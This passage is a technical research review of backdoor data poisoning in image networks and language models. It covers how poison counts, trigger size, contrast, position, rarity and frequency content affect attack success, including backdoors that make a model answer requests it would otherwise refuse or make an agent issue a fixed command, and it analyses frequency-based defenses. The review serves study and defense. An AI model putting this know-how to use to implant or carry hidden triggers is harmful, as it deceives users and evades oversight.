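If clean data do not use the trigger's direction at all, τ is zero and the requirement falls to 1/√C, whatever the size of the dataset. The calculation for frozen features shows why. With a penalty λ on the squared weight, the fraction becomes

F = mα²/(mα² + ns² + λ)

When s is zero, n drops out, and only the number of poisoned examples and the trigger's strength are weighed against the penalty. At a fixed strength, a constant number of poisoned examples is therefore enough, as in the earlier example with 9,900 clean inputs. Seddik and Seddik exclude the case where s is zero by assuming that clean data vary in every direction.

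When the trigger lies in an unused direction, the number of poisoned examples still matters. With a very faint patch in the corner of MNIST digits, Wang and colleagues measured attack success rates of 98 percent at a poison rate of 5 percent, 92 percent at 1 percent and 41 percent at 0.1 percent.

Text has many unused directions because an attacker can choose a word or string that never occurs in clean documents. Wang and colleagues extend their zero-variance theorem to models that generate text or images. In their translation experiment, a trigger word produced the attacker's chosen output more than 96 percent of the time. The near-constant counts in language models may therefore be due more to the trigger's absence from clean text than to the π^(−1/4) law.

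## Measured effects of trigger size, contrast, position and poison rate

In the linear calculation, the number of poisoned examples needed is inversely proportional to the trigger's squared strength, so a patch with twice the area needs half as many poisoned images. The relationship is less regular in experiments on real networks. A patch's effect depends on how strongly the network's features respond to it, which its size in pixels only roughly predicts.

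### Patch size in pretrained networks

Abad and colleagues varied the properties of patch triggers across roughly 10,000 poisoned image networks. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet (photographs in 200 classes) with the AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152 architectures. The trigger was a black, white or green square in the middle or a corner of the image, with sides of 4, 6 or 8 percent of the image's width. They poisoned between 0.5 and 2 percent of the training set and changed the labels of the poisoned images.

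All four networks were pretrained on other images, and the researchers froze most of the pretrained weights. Training on the poisoned data could do little more than change how a network combined its existing features. The study therefore measures how easily a network can use pretrained features to detect a patch, which may differ from how easily it would learn to detect the patch from scratch.

Small changes in trigger size had large effects on attack success. The success rate against ResNet on CIFAR-10 rose from 40 percent to more than 90 percent when the sides of a black patch in the bottom right corner grew from 6 to 8 percent of the image's width, at a poison rate of 1 percent. On MNIST, the success rate against AlexNet rose from about 10 percent with the two smaller trigger sizes to as much as 80 percent with the largest. A rate of about 10 percent probably just reflects the test images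 that already belong to the target class.

Abad and colleagues conclude that trigger size matters more than poison rate. The comparison is fairly even, since the patch's area and the poison rate both quadruple from the lowest setting to the highest. The linear calculation would weight them equally. One possible reason size matters more is that the deeper layers of these networks work at a lower resolution, so a very small patch may barely affect the features that the last layer uses.

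AlexNet hardly learned the trigger when the researchers trained only its last layer. The attack began to work once they unfroze its three final, fully connected layers, but AlexNet remained the most resistant of the four networks. Its results are hard to compare with the others because the paper is inconsistent about whether the main experiments also unfroze some of its earlier layers.

Abad and colleagues suspect that dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, contributes to this resistance. They also point to capacity, since VGG has the most neurons and was usually the easiest to attack, but capacity is a weak explanation when most of the weights are frozen. Batch normalization may matter more. AlexNet has no batch-normalization layers, while the other three networks do, and the researchers left those layers trainable. They rescale and shift features throughout the network,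 so training could amplify the features that responded to the patch.

### Color and position

Black patches in the corners of MNIST images mostly failed as triggers. The corners are already black, so the patches changed almost nothing and their strength was close to zero. White patches in the same corners worked. Contrast also mattered on CIFAR-10. At a poison rate of 0.5 percent, attacks on GoogLeNet succeeded about 10 percent of the time with a small black patch and almost 90 percent of the time with a small white one. Those two patches were in different corners, but small white patches also did better than black ones in the same corner.

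The best patch position depended on the dataset. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, small patches generally worked better in the corners than in the middle, while the largest patches worked about equally well everywhere. On TinyImageNet, patches worked in the middle, but success rates in the corners were mostly near zero, although the largest green patch reached up to 40 percent in a corner.

The theory that triggers work best where clean data vary least could explain the MNIST result, because pixels vary far more in the middle of a digit image than in the corners. It does not explain why TinyImageNet shows the opposite pattern. Abad and colleagues note that objects in TinyImageNet are less often centered, but they did not test whether this causes the pattern.

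### Moving the trigger after training

These experiments used the same patch in training and at test time. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) trained a VGG-19 and a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 with one version of a patch and tested them with others. The training patch was a 3×3 black and gray square in the bottom right corner of the image. The attack succeeded on every test image when the patch was in its original position. Moving the patch by two or three pixels cut the success rate to below 50 percent.

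Flipping the whole test image, which also moves the patch, lowered the success rate even more, to about 1 percent in both networks. Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

The gray pixels had a value of 128 in training. At test time, the patch soon stopped working as it got darker, but brighter patches worked as well as the original. A linear detector behaves this way, because its response grows with the trigger's strength and the model predicts the target label once that response passes some threshold.

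A linear detector would also depend on the trigger's position. If a 3×3 patch moves sideways by two pixels, only three of its nine pixels still overlap the original area, and if it moves by three, none do. The measured drop is therefore roughly what a fixed template in the corner would produce.

The effect of position is still surprising in a convolutional network, since Geirhos and colleagues found that such a network could not use position to tell stars from moons. The networks of Li, Zhai and colleagues may have used the edge of the image as a reference point, because convolutions there cover artificial padding as well as pixels. Convolutional networks also reduce the resolution in steps, so a shift of two or three pixels can change the values that reach the later layers. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

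The network learned a narrower feature than "a gray square". Nothing in the training data favored the broader rule, because every poisoned image had the patch in the same place. Applying random transformations to the poisoned images during training made the backdoor much more robust to changes at test time. Which rule is simpler depends on the measure. A rule that ignores position has a shorter description, but a linear classifier on pixels can only express the rule with a fixed position. Anyone claiming that networks learn triggers because triggers are simple therefore has to specify both the pattern the attacker used and the rule the network learned.

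### 250 documents in a pretraining corpus

Studies of language models have focused most on whether a backdoor's success depends on the poison rate or the poison count. In 2025, Souly and colleagues found that the poison count needed stayed nearly constant as models and datasets grew. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The main corpora had about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so they ranged from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens. The team also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice that amount of text.

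Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then a fixed trigger string, then random gibberish. The backdoor worked if the model produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success.

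The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 for every model size by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the tokens in the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest.

Clean data may still dilute the effect of poisoned examples. The models trained on more clean data were also larger, and a larger model may learn more from each poisoned example, which would offset the dilution. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) supports this possibility. In its fine-tuning experiments, a model with 7 billion parameters needed fewer poisoned examples than one with 1.5 billion, although the larger model's results at high poison counts come from single runs. The pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues varied the amount of text only fourfold at a fixed model size.

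In a second set of experiments, the researchers used a single model, Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed training it and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger of three invented Latin-sounding words. They varied the poison rate from 0.1 to 5 percent and found that attack success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on so far.

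Packing many poisoned examples into one batch made each of them less effective. When all 1,024 examples in a batch carried the trigger, the model needed about four such batches, or some 4,100 examples, to learn the backdoor. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive weight updates that include poisoned data. If so, even the number of poisoned examples is partly a proxy for the number of these updates.

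### Poison counts in fine-tuning

The fine-tuning experiments covered a much wider range of amounts of clean data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct so that a trigger made it answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. Based on their fitted curve, an 80 percent success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in the smaller dataset and 34 in the larger one. In the single-neuron model with learned features, a trigger would have to be about three times as strong to still work after the same 100-fold dilution. The fine-tuning result is closer to the theory for triggers in directions that clean data do not use.

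The German backdoor gave a similar result in OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. Its success rate passed 80 percent with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The number needed depended more on the learning rate than on dataset size. On the smallest dataset, raising the learning rate 16-fold reduced the number from 90 to 20.

It may also depend on the kind of clean data. In the Llama experiments, the researchers gave the model a direct contrast by matching every poisoned example with a similar request that had no trigger and received a refusal. The additional clean data consisted of unrelated harmless instructions. In Clarke and colleagues' dataset of 30,000 number lists, a model answered the trigger name in German 58.7 percent of the time when 30 percent of the lists were poisoned, but never when all of them were, leaving no clean lists for contrast.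 A higher poison rate can therefore weaken a backdoor, even when the dataset stays the same size.

Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, also report that the number of poisoned examples needed to implant a backdoor during fine-tuning is nearly constant, at about 50 for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

### When 250 documents are not enough

Producing gibberish is an easy behavior to learn and to measure. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more specific behavior, issuing one particular command when the trigger was present. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then trained them further on clean data to operate a computer through typed commands. They counted a test prompt as a success if the command appeared in any of 32 attempts, which is a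 generous measure.

With 250 poisoned documents, the success rate was zero in all five runs. With 50,000 poisoned documents and a rare string as the trigger, it was 0.6 percent for the smallest model, 20.8 percent for the middle one and 0.8 percent for the largest. These results give no evidence that a constant number of poisoned documents is enough across model sizes, but each rate comes from a single run, and success rates can vary a lot between runs that differ only in their random seed. At a poison rate of 0.1 percent, three such runs of the largest model had success rates between 3.8 and 20.0 percent.

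The clean training may have removed backdoors the models had learned. Souly and colleagues mostly measured success right after poisoning. When they trained poisoned models to answer German questions in English, the German backdoor almost disappeared from Pythia, and 50 to 100 such examples greatly weakened it in GPT-3.5-turbo. Hu and colleagues' tests cannot separate learning from forgetting, because a model straight out of pretraining cannot yet follow the conversation format the tests use.

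Model size had a clearer effect. With an ordinary-looking trigger at a poison rate of 0.1 percent, the average success rate rose from 13.1 percent for the smallest model to 51.9 and 92.7 percent for the larger two. All three were trained on the same amount of text, so the larger models did not also have more clean data.

### How quickly models learn different triggers

Most of these studies record only whether a backdoor works in the finished model. Souly and colleagues also tracked it during pretraining. Models of different sizes acquired the backdoor after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents, especially when the corpus contained 500 of them. But the larger models were trained on larger corpora, where the poisoned documents were spread much more thinly, so the 13-billion-parameter model had to process about 20 times as much text as the smallest model to acquire the backdoor.

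Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Poisoning the Genome*, compared how models learn different triggers. They trained two models on DNA, which can be treated as text with four letters. A small version of Evo 2 read one letter per token, and a GENERator model read six. The triggers were the TATA box and the CTCF motif, which both occur in natural DNA, and a "nullomer", a sequence absent from every genome in the training data. The models were meant to produce a fixed sequence after a trigger.

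The researchers increased the amount of poison during training and tested saved versions of each model. No trigger worked until at least 0.35 percent of the data used so far was poisoned. The table gives the poisoned share at which each backdoor first worked on about 80 percent of test prompts.

| Trigger | Evo 2 | GENERator |
|---|---|---|
| CTCF motif | 0.6 percent | 0.55 percent |
| TATA box | just above 0.63 percent | never |
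| Nullomer | 0.69 percent | 0.80 percent |

The nullomer was the slowest of the triggers that worked, which is unexpected if absence from clean data makes a trigger easy to learn. However, its output was also a more complicated repeating sequence, while the two natural motifs led to a long run of the letter A. The delay may therefore come from the output rather than the trigger.

The TATA box failed as a trigger in GENERator. It consists of two tokens, and the second is the third most common token in the training data. That second token occurred about 31 million times in ordinary DNA and about 27,000 times in the trigger. Koilakos and colleagues found that the model's next prediction depended mostly on this last token, so the ordinary examples outweighed the poisoned ones.

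The researchers had removed every natural occurrence of the two tokens together, so the complete trigger still predicted the attacker's output perfectly. Even with 27,000 examples, the model failed to learn this trigger, which required it to combine a common token with the one before it.

Token frequency cannot be the whole explanation, though. Evo 2 learned all three triggers even though each one ends in one of only four letters, all extremely common. Evo 2 has to combine many letters to predict DNA, which may make a longer combination more available to it.

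### Rare words, long triggers and repetition

Results on the effect of a trigger's rarity in ordinary language are mixed. Tan and colleagues found little difference between common and rare trigger words in fine-tuning. In the largest model Hu and colleagues tested, an ordinary-looking trigger succeeded 92.7 percent of the time, compared with 10.5 percent for a rare string. However, this is weak evidence about rarity itself, because the test prompts also differed. The ordinary trigger appeared in requests to set up software, while the rare string appeared next to unrelated tasks, where the attacker's command was less natural.

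*Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) studied whether backdoors pass to a new model trained on a backdoored model's outputs. They passed more often when their trigger words were more common in the transfer data. This result is about copying an existing backdoor, so common words could still be harder to learn as triggers when a backdoor is first created.

The length of a trigger mainly affects its precision. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), triggers of one to five words all had success rates above 94 percent, so even a single word was easy enough to learn. Longer triggers had slightly higher success rates, and false activations on ordinary requests fell from about 1 percent with one word to 0.1 percent with five.

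Repeating a trigger can act like making it stronger. *BadReasoner* (2025) trained a model to reason for longer as the number of repetitions rose from one to three. Four repetitions, which the model had never seen in training, lengthened its reasoning further. This resembles the result for brighter patches, although here the training data explicitly linked more repetitions to longer reasoning.

Text triggers also seem less tied to one position than the patch in the CIFAR-10 experiment. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) reports that triggers still work when long stretches of text separate them. A trigger does not have to consist of particular words. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), input length alone activated the backdoor every time in two language models. A length trigger has no obvious equivalent of patch size, so trigger strength in text needs its own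 definition.

The following table lists the main effects. All rows except the last describe finished models.

| Factor | Direction of effect | Size of effect | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch size | Larger patches work better | From 40 to over 90 percent success when the sides grow from 6 to 8 percent of image width | Abad and colleagues: ResNet-152, CIFAR-10, 1 percent poisoned, most layers frozen |
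| Patch contrast | More contrast with the background helps | Black patches mostly fail in MNIST corners and white ones work | Abad and colleagues: most layers frozen |
| Patch position in training | Depends on the dataset | Near zero in most TinyImageNet corners, but effective in the middle | Abad and colleagues: small patches on MNIST and CIFAR-10 show the opposite tendency |
| Patch position at test time | Moving the patch weakens the backdoor | From 100 to below 50 percent after two or three pixels | Li, Zhai and colleagues: CIFAR-10, fixed position in training |
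| Number of poisoned documents | More documents help, with a threshold | Failure with 100, success with 250 | Souly and colleagues: gibberish behavior, measured right after pretraining |
| Amount of clean data | Little effect | 50 to 90 poisoned examples for 80 percent success in datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 | Souly and colleagues: GPT-3.5-turbo fine-tuning |
| Learning rate | A higher rate reduces the number needed | From 90 to 20 poisoned examples | Souly and colleagues: GPT-3.5-turbo, 1,000 examples, 16-fold increase |
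| Model size | Larger models learn or keep the backdoor better | From 13.1 to 92.7 percent success | Hu and colleagues: 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, 0.1 percent poisoned, 32 attempts |
| Trigger length in words | Longer triggers are more precise | False activations fall from about 1 to 0.1 percent | *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*: one to five words |
| Choice of DNA trigger | Changes the speed of learning | 80 percent success at 0.55 to 0.80 percent poisoned, or never | Koilakos and colleagues: outputs also differ between triggers |

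## Spectral bias and the smoothness of the trigger rule

Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions, whose output changes gradually as the input changes, before rapidly varying ones. Some researchers think networks learn backdoors so quickly because the rule "trigger present, so target label" is smooth in this sense.

### Slow waves before fast ones

Spectral bias is the tendency of neural networks to fit low frequencies before high ones during training. *Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the function sin(x) + sin(2x), which combines a slow wave with one that oscillates twice as fast. Early in training, the network's output is close to sin(x), and the faster wave appears later.

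Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, measured spectral bias by training a six-layer network on a sum of ten waves with between 5 and 50 cycles over the interval from 0 to 1. The network learned the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave had ten times the amplitude of the slowest. After training, random changes to the weights damaged the fast waves much more than the slow ones. Therefore, only a few precise combinations of weights produce fast waves.

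Their explanation for ReLU networks has three steps:

1. The output consists of linear pieces, so its fast waves are weak unless the slopes are steep, which requires large weights.
2. Gradient descent increases the weights only gradually.
3. Changing a weight affects fast waves less than slow ones. The error at frequency k shrinks at a rate of at most order k^(−Δ), where Δ lies between 1 and the number of inputs.

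If the rate were exactly proportional to k^(−Δ), the error on the 50-cycle wave would shrink a tenth as fast as the error on the 5-cycle wave for Δ = 1, and a hundredth as fast for Δ = 2. Xu and colleagues likewise attribute the bias to the smoothness of common activation functions. *Theory of the Frequency Principle for General Deep Neural Networks* (2019) extends the analysis to deep networks in general.

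### Measuring function frequency in image networks

A CIFAR-10 network has 3,072 inputs, far too many for a full Fourier transform, so Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) used two indirect methods in *Spectral Bias in Practice*. In one, adapted from Rahaman and colleagues, they added a wave to the training labels, so that the probability assigned to the correct class rose and fell with the length of the image's pixel vector. They then checked whether the network reproduced the wave on new images. Networks learned slow waves almost immediately but did not learn the fastest ones in 250 passes through the data.

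The other method blends one test image into another and records the network's output at 50 to 100 points along the way. A Fourier transform of these outputs shows how much of their variation is rapid. As networks trained on CIFAR-10, their output became smoother on paths between images of the same class and less smooth on paths between images of different classes. This difference was larger in more accurate networks. A good classifier's output is therefore nearly flat within a class and steep between classes, so its measured frequency depends on which images the researchers choose.

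### Function frequency is not image frequency

Image frequency describes how quickly brightness changes between neighboring pixels. A uniformly gray picture contains only the lowest frequency, while a sharp edge contains high ones. Function frequency describes how quickly the network's output changes as the pixel values change.

He, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization*, warn that researchers often confuse function frequency with image frequency. Networks learn low function frequencies first, but which image frequencies they learn first depends on the dataset. With natural photographs, they usually learn low image frequencies first because those dominate the photographs. The two kinds of frequency are connected, since Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that a network learned wave-like label functions more easily when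 the waves ran along directions of low image frequency. They could not determine whether this came from the photographs or from the convolutional architecture.

A trigger with a high image frequency can require a smoother function than one with a low image frequency. A bold checkerboard has a high image frequency, but it moves the image a long way in input space, so the output can change gradually between the original image and the triggered one. A faint, smooth brightness gradient has a low image frequency, but it moves the image only a short way, so the output has to change over that short distance.

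### The low-frequency ratio of a backdoor

In *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used function frequency to study backdoors. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews labeled positive or negative. The trigger was either a few rare letter strings or a fixed sentence. They analyzed the network's outputs on clean inputs, which they call the clean mapping, separately from its outputs on triggered inputs, the backdoor mapping.

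To separate low from high frequencies, they used a filter from Xu and colleagues. It replaces each output y_i with a weighted average over all the texts in the set:

y_i(low) = Σ_j G_ij y_j / Σ_j G_ij, with G_ij = e^(−‖e_i − e_j‖²/(2δ))

Here e_i is the list of word vectors that represents text i, and δ sets the width of the filter. Similar texts get large weights, so the average removes rapid variation. The remainder, y_i − y_i(low), is the high-frequency part. The low-frequency ratio is the size of the low-frequency part divided by the size of the whole output. Xu and colleagues tried a wide range of filter widths, while Wu and colleagues set δ to 4.

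The backdoor mapping's low-frequency ratio stayed near 1.0 throughout training, above the clean mapping's. Its high-frequency ratio was typically about a hundredth of the clean mapping's, which rose gradually. The low-frequency error on triggered inputs fluctuated at first and then fell quickly, while the error on clean inputs fell slowly. Wu and colleagues conclude that networks learn backdoors faster because the backdoor mapping has a lower frequency.

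### Why the ratio is close to 1

The rule "if the trigger is present, output the target label" gives the same output whatever the rest of the text contains. Any weighted average of identical output vectors is that same vector, so the low-frequency ratio is exactly 1 for any filter width and any texts. A ratio near 1 on triggered inputs therefore follows from the backdoor's success and cannot explain it. A classifier at the start of training can also have a ratio close to 1 if it gives roughly the same output for every text.

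The result on convergence has a similar problem. All triggered examples have the same target label, so the target is entirely low-frequency. The low-frequency error is therefore close to the ordinary error on triggered inputs, and its rapid fall mostly repeats the earlier finding of Li and colleagues that the loss falls faster on poisoned examples. The high-frequency part of the target is zero, so its relative error is undefined.

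The comparison with the clean mapping is also uneven, because the clean texts include both positive and negative reviews. If the researchers had measured only positive reviews, the target would again have been constant and the ratio exactly 1, even though recognizing a positive review is the difficult part of the task. The measure leaves out the corresponding part of the backdoor, which is telling inputs with the trigger from inputs without it.

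Suppose the filter instead covers a negative review and its triggered copy together. The outputs are −1 and +1, and d is the distance between the two texts. With δ = 4, the low-frequency ratio is as follows:

| Distance d | Weight of the other text | Low-frequency ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

The same rule can thus be almost entirely high-frequency or almost entirely low-frequency, depending on how far the trigger moves the input. For text, this distance depends partly on the representation. If a review is represented as a list of word vectors, inserting a word near the start shifts every later word by one place and changes nearly the whole list, while inserting it at the end changes very little.

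Image triggers often move the input only a short distance. A 3×3 patch with a contrast of 0.5 in all three color channels moves an image by a Euclidean distance of 2.6, while two CIFAR-10 images whose pixel values typically differ by 0.25 are about 14 apart. For the same change in output, the network's average slope must therefore be more than five times as steep on the path to the triggered image. However, a steep function doesn't have to be a high-frequency one, because a linear detector can rise steeply without oscillating. This may be why networks can learn small patches early despite spectral bias.

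### Does the ratio predict how easily a network learns a trigger?

For every trigger with a single target label, the target has a ratio of 1 when the ratio is measured on triggered inputs alone. The ratio therefore cannot explain why slightly larger patches worked much better in Abad and colleagues' experiments, or why one DNA model never learned the TATA box as a trigger.

If we measure function frequency across the jump from an image to its triggered copy, we should expect networks to learn strong triggers more easily than faint ones. The evidence on patch size and contrast mostly agrees, but we can already predict this from trigger strength without Fourier analysis. Function frequency would improve on that prediction if we could use it before training to rank equally strong triggers by how easily networks learn them. Researchers could test this by applying the interpolation method of Fridovich-Keil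 and colleagues to paths between images and their triggered copies.

### A defense based on frequency

Wu and colleagues also tried to weaken backdoors by making the clean task easier to learn. Their defense, MuScleLoRA, has three components:

- **Low-rank adaptation** freezes the pretrained model and trains only small added matrices, which reduces its capacity to learn anything new.
- **Frequency scaling** multiplies signals inside one of the added modules by several factors, from 1 to 28 for the smaller version of BERT. A function that varies rapidly in the original signal varies more slowly in the stretched one, so the network should learn it sooner.
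- **Gradient alignment** steers each update toward the direction that a small set of clean examples favors. The set contains 96 examples for BERT and 128 for larger models.

They tested four attacks on four datasets, using words, a sentence, a syntactic structure or a writing style as the trigger. At a poison rate of 10 percent, the average attack success rate for BERT fell from 84 to 11 percent, though it was still 23 percent on SST-2.

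They also removed components one at a time. The table shows their results, as percentages averaged over the four attacks, for SST-2 and AG News, a dataset of news articles in four categories.

| Components | Attack success, SST-2 | Clean accuracy, SST-2 | Attack success, AG News | Clean accuracy, AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3 | 91.3 | 84.6 | 92.6 |
| Low-rank adaptation | 68.0 | 88.9 | 69.8 | 89.0 |
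| Gradient alignment | 86.8 | 90.8 | 88.8 | 92.8 |
| Low-rank adaptation and scaling | 52.4 | 87.4 | 68.0 | 89.5 |
| Low-rank adaptation and alignment | 32.4 | 82.1 | 4.4 | 85.0 |
| All three | 22.6 | 87.2 | 6.5 | 87.4 |

Most of the protection comes from combining reduced capacity with clean data. Without clean data, scaling lowered attack success by 16 percentage points on SST-2 but by only 2 points on AG News. The SST-2 result is the best evidence here for the frequency account. In the full defense on AG News, attack success was slightly higher with scaling than without it. Scaling more consistently restored some of the clean accuracy lost to the other two components.

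Even that benefit may have little to do with frequency. The added module is linear in its input, so multiplying its internal signals by fixed factors does not change which functions it can represent. The scaling does increase the effect of a given weight update, much as a higher learning rate would. A useful control would be an unscaled version with a higher learning rate, but Wu and colleagues do not report one.

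Gradient alignment also complicates the results for larger models. Its settings for GPT2-XL and Llama-2-7B remove the original gradient entirely, so the clean examples determine the direction of every update and the poisoned data affect only its size. Attack success on SST-2 still averaged 23 percent for Llama-2-7B and reached 39 percent for the style trigger. Wu and colleagues suggest that style backdoors have a higher frequency but report no measurement of it. Much of the remaining attack success is probably ordinary misclassification of rewritten text.

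### Generative models

A classifier's backdoor has a constant output, but a text generator can easily learn a backdoor whose output varies with the input. In *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), the backdoored model answers a question normally and then adds a fixed misleading sentence, so the complete output still depends on the question. Llama-2-7B learned this behavior with attack success rates between 82 and 99 percent across three attacks and four question-answering datasets.

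MuScleLoRA worked less well here. On FreebaseQA, a set of trivia questions, it eliminated the backdoor but reduced clean accuracy from about 63 to 39 percent. On CoQA, whose questions refer to a passage of text, attack success remained between 72 and 86 percent.

The group's new defense, GraCeFul, inspects the data before training. It computes the gradient that each training example produces in the model's output layer, applies a cosine transform to it, and keeps the low-frequency part. It then sorts the examples into two clusters and discards the smaller one. This reduced attack success to zero for all three attacks on all four datasets.

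The frequency in this method describes how values change across the rows and columns of the gradient table, so it differs from both function frequency and image frequency. Renumbering the model's vocabulary would rearrange the rows and alter these frequencies without changing what the model computes. All poisoned examples also contain the same added sentence, which by itself could make their gradients similar. Consistent with this, the method worked with gradients from the last layers but failed with those from the first attention layer. Wu and colleagues instead attribute the difference to a stronger frequency effect in deep layers. Their ablations vary the layer and the clustering algorithm but not the cosine transform, so they do not show that the transform matters.

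*ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the low-frequency explanation for training shared among several organizations. When the data was divided among ten participants, GraCeFul found only 47 to 79 percent of the poisoned examples, while the paper's own method, which compares clusters across participants, found at least 92 percent. These results show that gradients can identify poisoned data, but they do not measure how smooth the backdoor rule is.

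Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, give an explanation that fits poorly with the idea of a simpler backdoor. They decompose each example's gradient into independent directions, whose strengths are its singular values, and measure how evenly the gradient is spread across them. With p_j as the share of direction j among the 16 strongest, the score is

H = −Σ_j p_j log p_j / log 16

A score near 0 means that one direction dominates, and a score of 1 means that all 16 are equally strong. Poisoned examples had higher scores than clean ones. Filtering by this score removed every poisoned example in the main tests on Llama-2-7B and reduced attack success to zero, although it also discarded some clean data.

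Zhao and colleagues reason that a model has to learn two things at once from a poisoned example, the normal answer and the response to the trigger. Answer length may also contribute, because each output token adds at most one independent direction to the output layer's gradient. A short answer followed by a long fixed sentence can therefore produce a gradient that spans more directions than the short answer alone would.

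## The frequency content of trigger images

A trigger's frequency content depends only on the image, so researchers can measure it before training a network. If triggers work best in directions where clean data vary least, the best triggers should use frequencies that are rare in photographs.

### The spectrum of a photograph

The discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses, rewrites an image as a sum of fixed wave patterns. A 32×32 grayscale image needs 1,024 of them. The first is uniform gray, the next few change gradually from one side to the other, and the last is close to a checkerboard that alternates at every pixel. Each pattern's coefficient measures how much of that pattern the image contains, and the square of the coefficient is the pattern's power. The Fourier transform is similar but gives each wave an amplitude and a phase, which is the wave's position. Both transforms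 are additive, so adding a trigger to an image adds the trigger's coefficients to the image's.

Neighboring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colors, and sharp edges are scarce, so low frequencies dominate. Zeng, Park and colleagues note in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021) that the average spectrum of natural images falls roughly as 1/f², where f is the frequency. If power falls this way, the standard deviation of the coefficients falls as 1/f. The table applies this to a trigger whose amplitude is half the standard deviation at frequency 1.

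| Image frequency | Natural power | Natural standard deviation | Trigger amplitude in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 2 |
| 16 | 1/256 | 1/16 | 8 |

The same trigger stands out sixteen times as much at frequency 16 as at frequency 1. If the coefficients follow a bell curve around zero, about 31 percent of clean images already contain at least this much of the pattern at frequency 1, about 2 percent do at frequency 4, and practically none do at frequency 16.

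In the single-neuron model of Seddik and Seddik, a trigger's effect depends on its length in standard deviations. Taken literally, the model implies that a sixteenfold gain in this length would allow a poison rate 256 times lower with frozen features and about 65,000 times lower with learned ones. The penalty on large weights limits this gain, as in the linear analysis of *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*.

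### The highest frequency as a trigger

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Checkerboard* which fixed brightness pattern makes the best trigger when no pixel may change by more than a set amount. They scored each pattern by its squared length in standard deviations and assumed that neighboring pixels in photographs tend to be similar. The score then grows with both the squared pixel changes and the squared differences between neighbors. If every change lies between −1 and 1, a squared difference is at most 4. All neighbors reach this maximum only if the pattern alternates between −1 and 1 at every pixel, so the best trigger is a checkerboard, which has the highest spatial frequency possible in an image.

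The derivation concerns how well the trigger separates triggered images from clean ones. Yang and colleagues separately tested whether a network learns the trigger, using clean-label poisoning. On CIFAR-10, poisoning 20 images, or 0.04 percent of the training set, gave an attack success rate of up to 95.72 percent, with no pixel value changed by more than 10/255. By contrast, the corner patch of Turner and colleagues mostly failed even when added to 1,250 correctly labeled images.

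Trigger size does not explain the difference. A change of 10/255 in all 3,072 values has a Euclidean length of about 2.2, slightly less than the 2.6 for a 3×3 color patch with a contrast of 0.5. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, poisoning 0.4 percent of the images with changes of up to 16/255 gave a success rate above 83 percent.

### High frequencies in ordinary triggers

Triggers that nobody designed for their frequency content usually contain high frequencies anyway. Zeng and colleagues compared the average spectra of clean images with those of images carrying eight kinds of trigger, including patches, a watermark, a blended cartoon and faint perturbations. All eight left strong high-frequency traces, for several reasons:

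- A small patch is concentrated in space, so its power is spread over many frequencies.
- A watermark or a blended picture is unrelated to the image beneath it, which increases the differences between neighboring pixels.
- The faint perturbations with a limited Euclidean length were high-frequency patterns to begin with.
- Image generators, which produced one trigger made of facial features, leave high-frequency traces when they enlarge a small internal image.

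The simplest patch trigger, a single bright pixel, is mostly high-frequency when measured against the natural variation in photographs. The pixel contains every frequency equally, while photographs contain less of the higher ones. In a row of pixels with frequencies from 1 to 16 and natural power falling as 1/f², each frequency contributes in proportion to f² to the pixel's squared length in standard deviations. The upper half of the range therefore supplies 86 percent of the total.

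Zeng and colleagues trained a detector on the cosine transforms of clean images and of copies altered with random blocks, noise, shadows or blended pictures. Its training data included none of the eight triggers used to test it, but it detected an average of 98.5 percent of the images that carried them. A detector that used pixels instead of cosine transforms detected between 0 and 72 percent on CIFAR-10.

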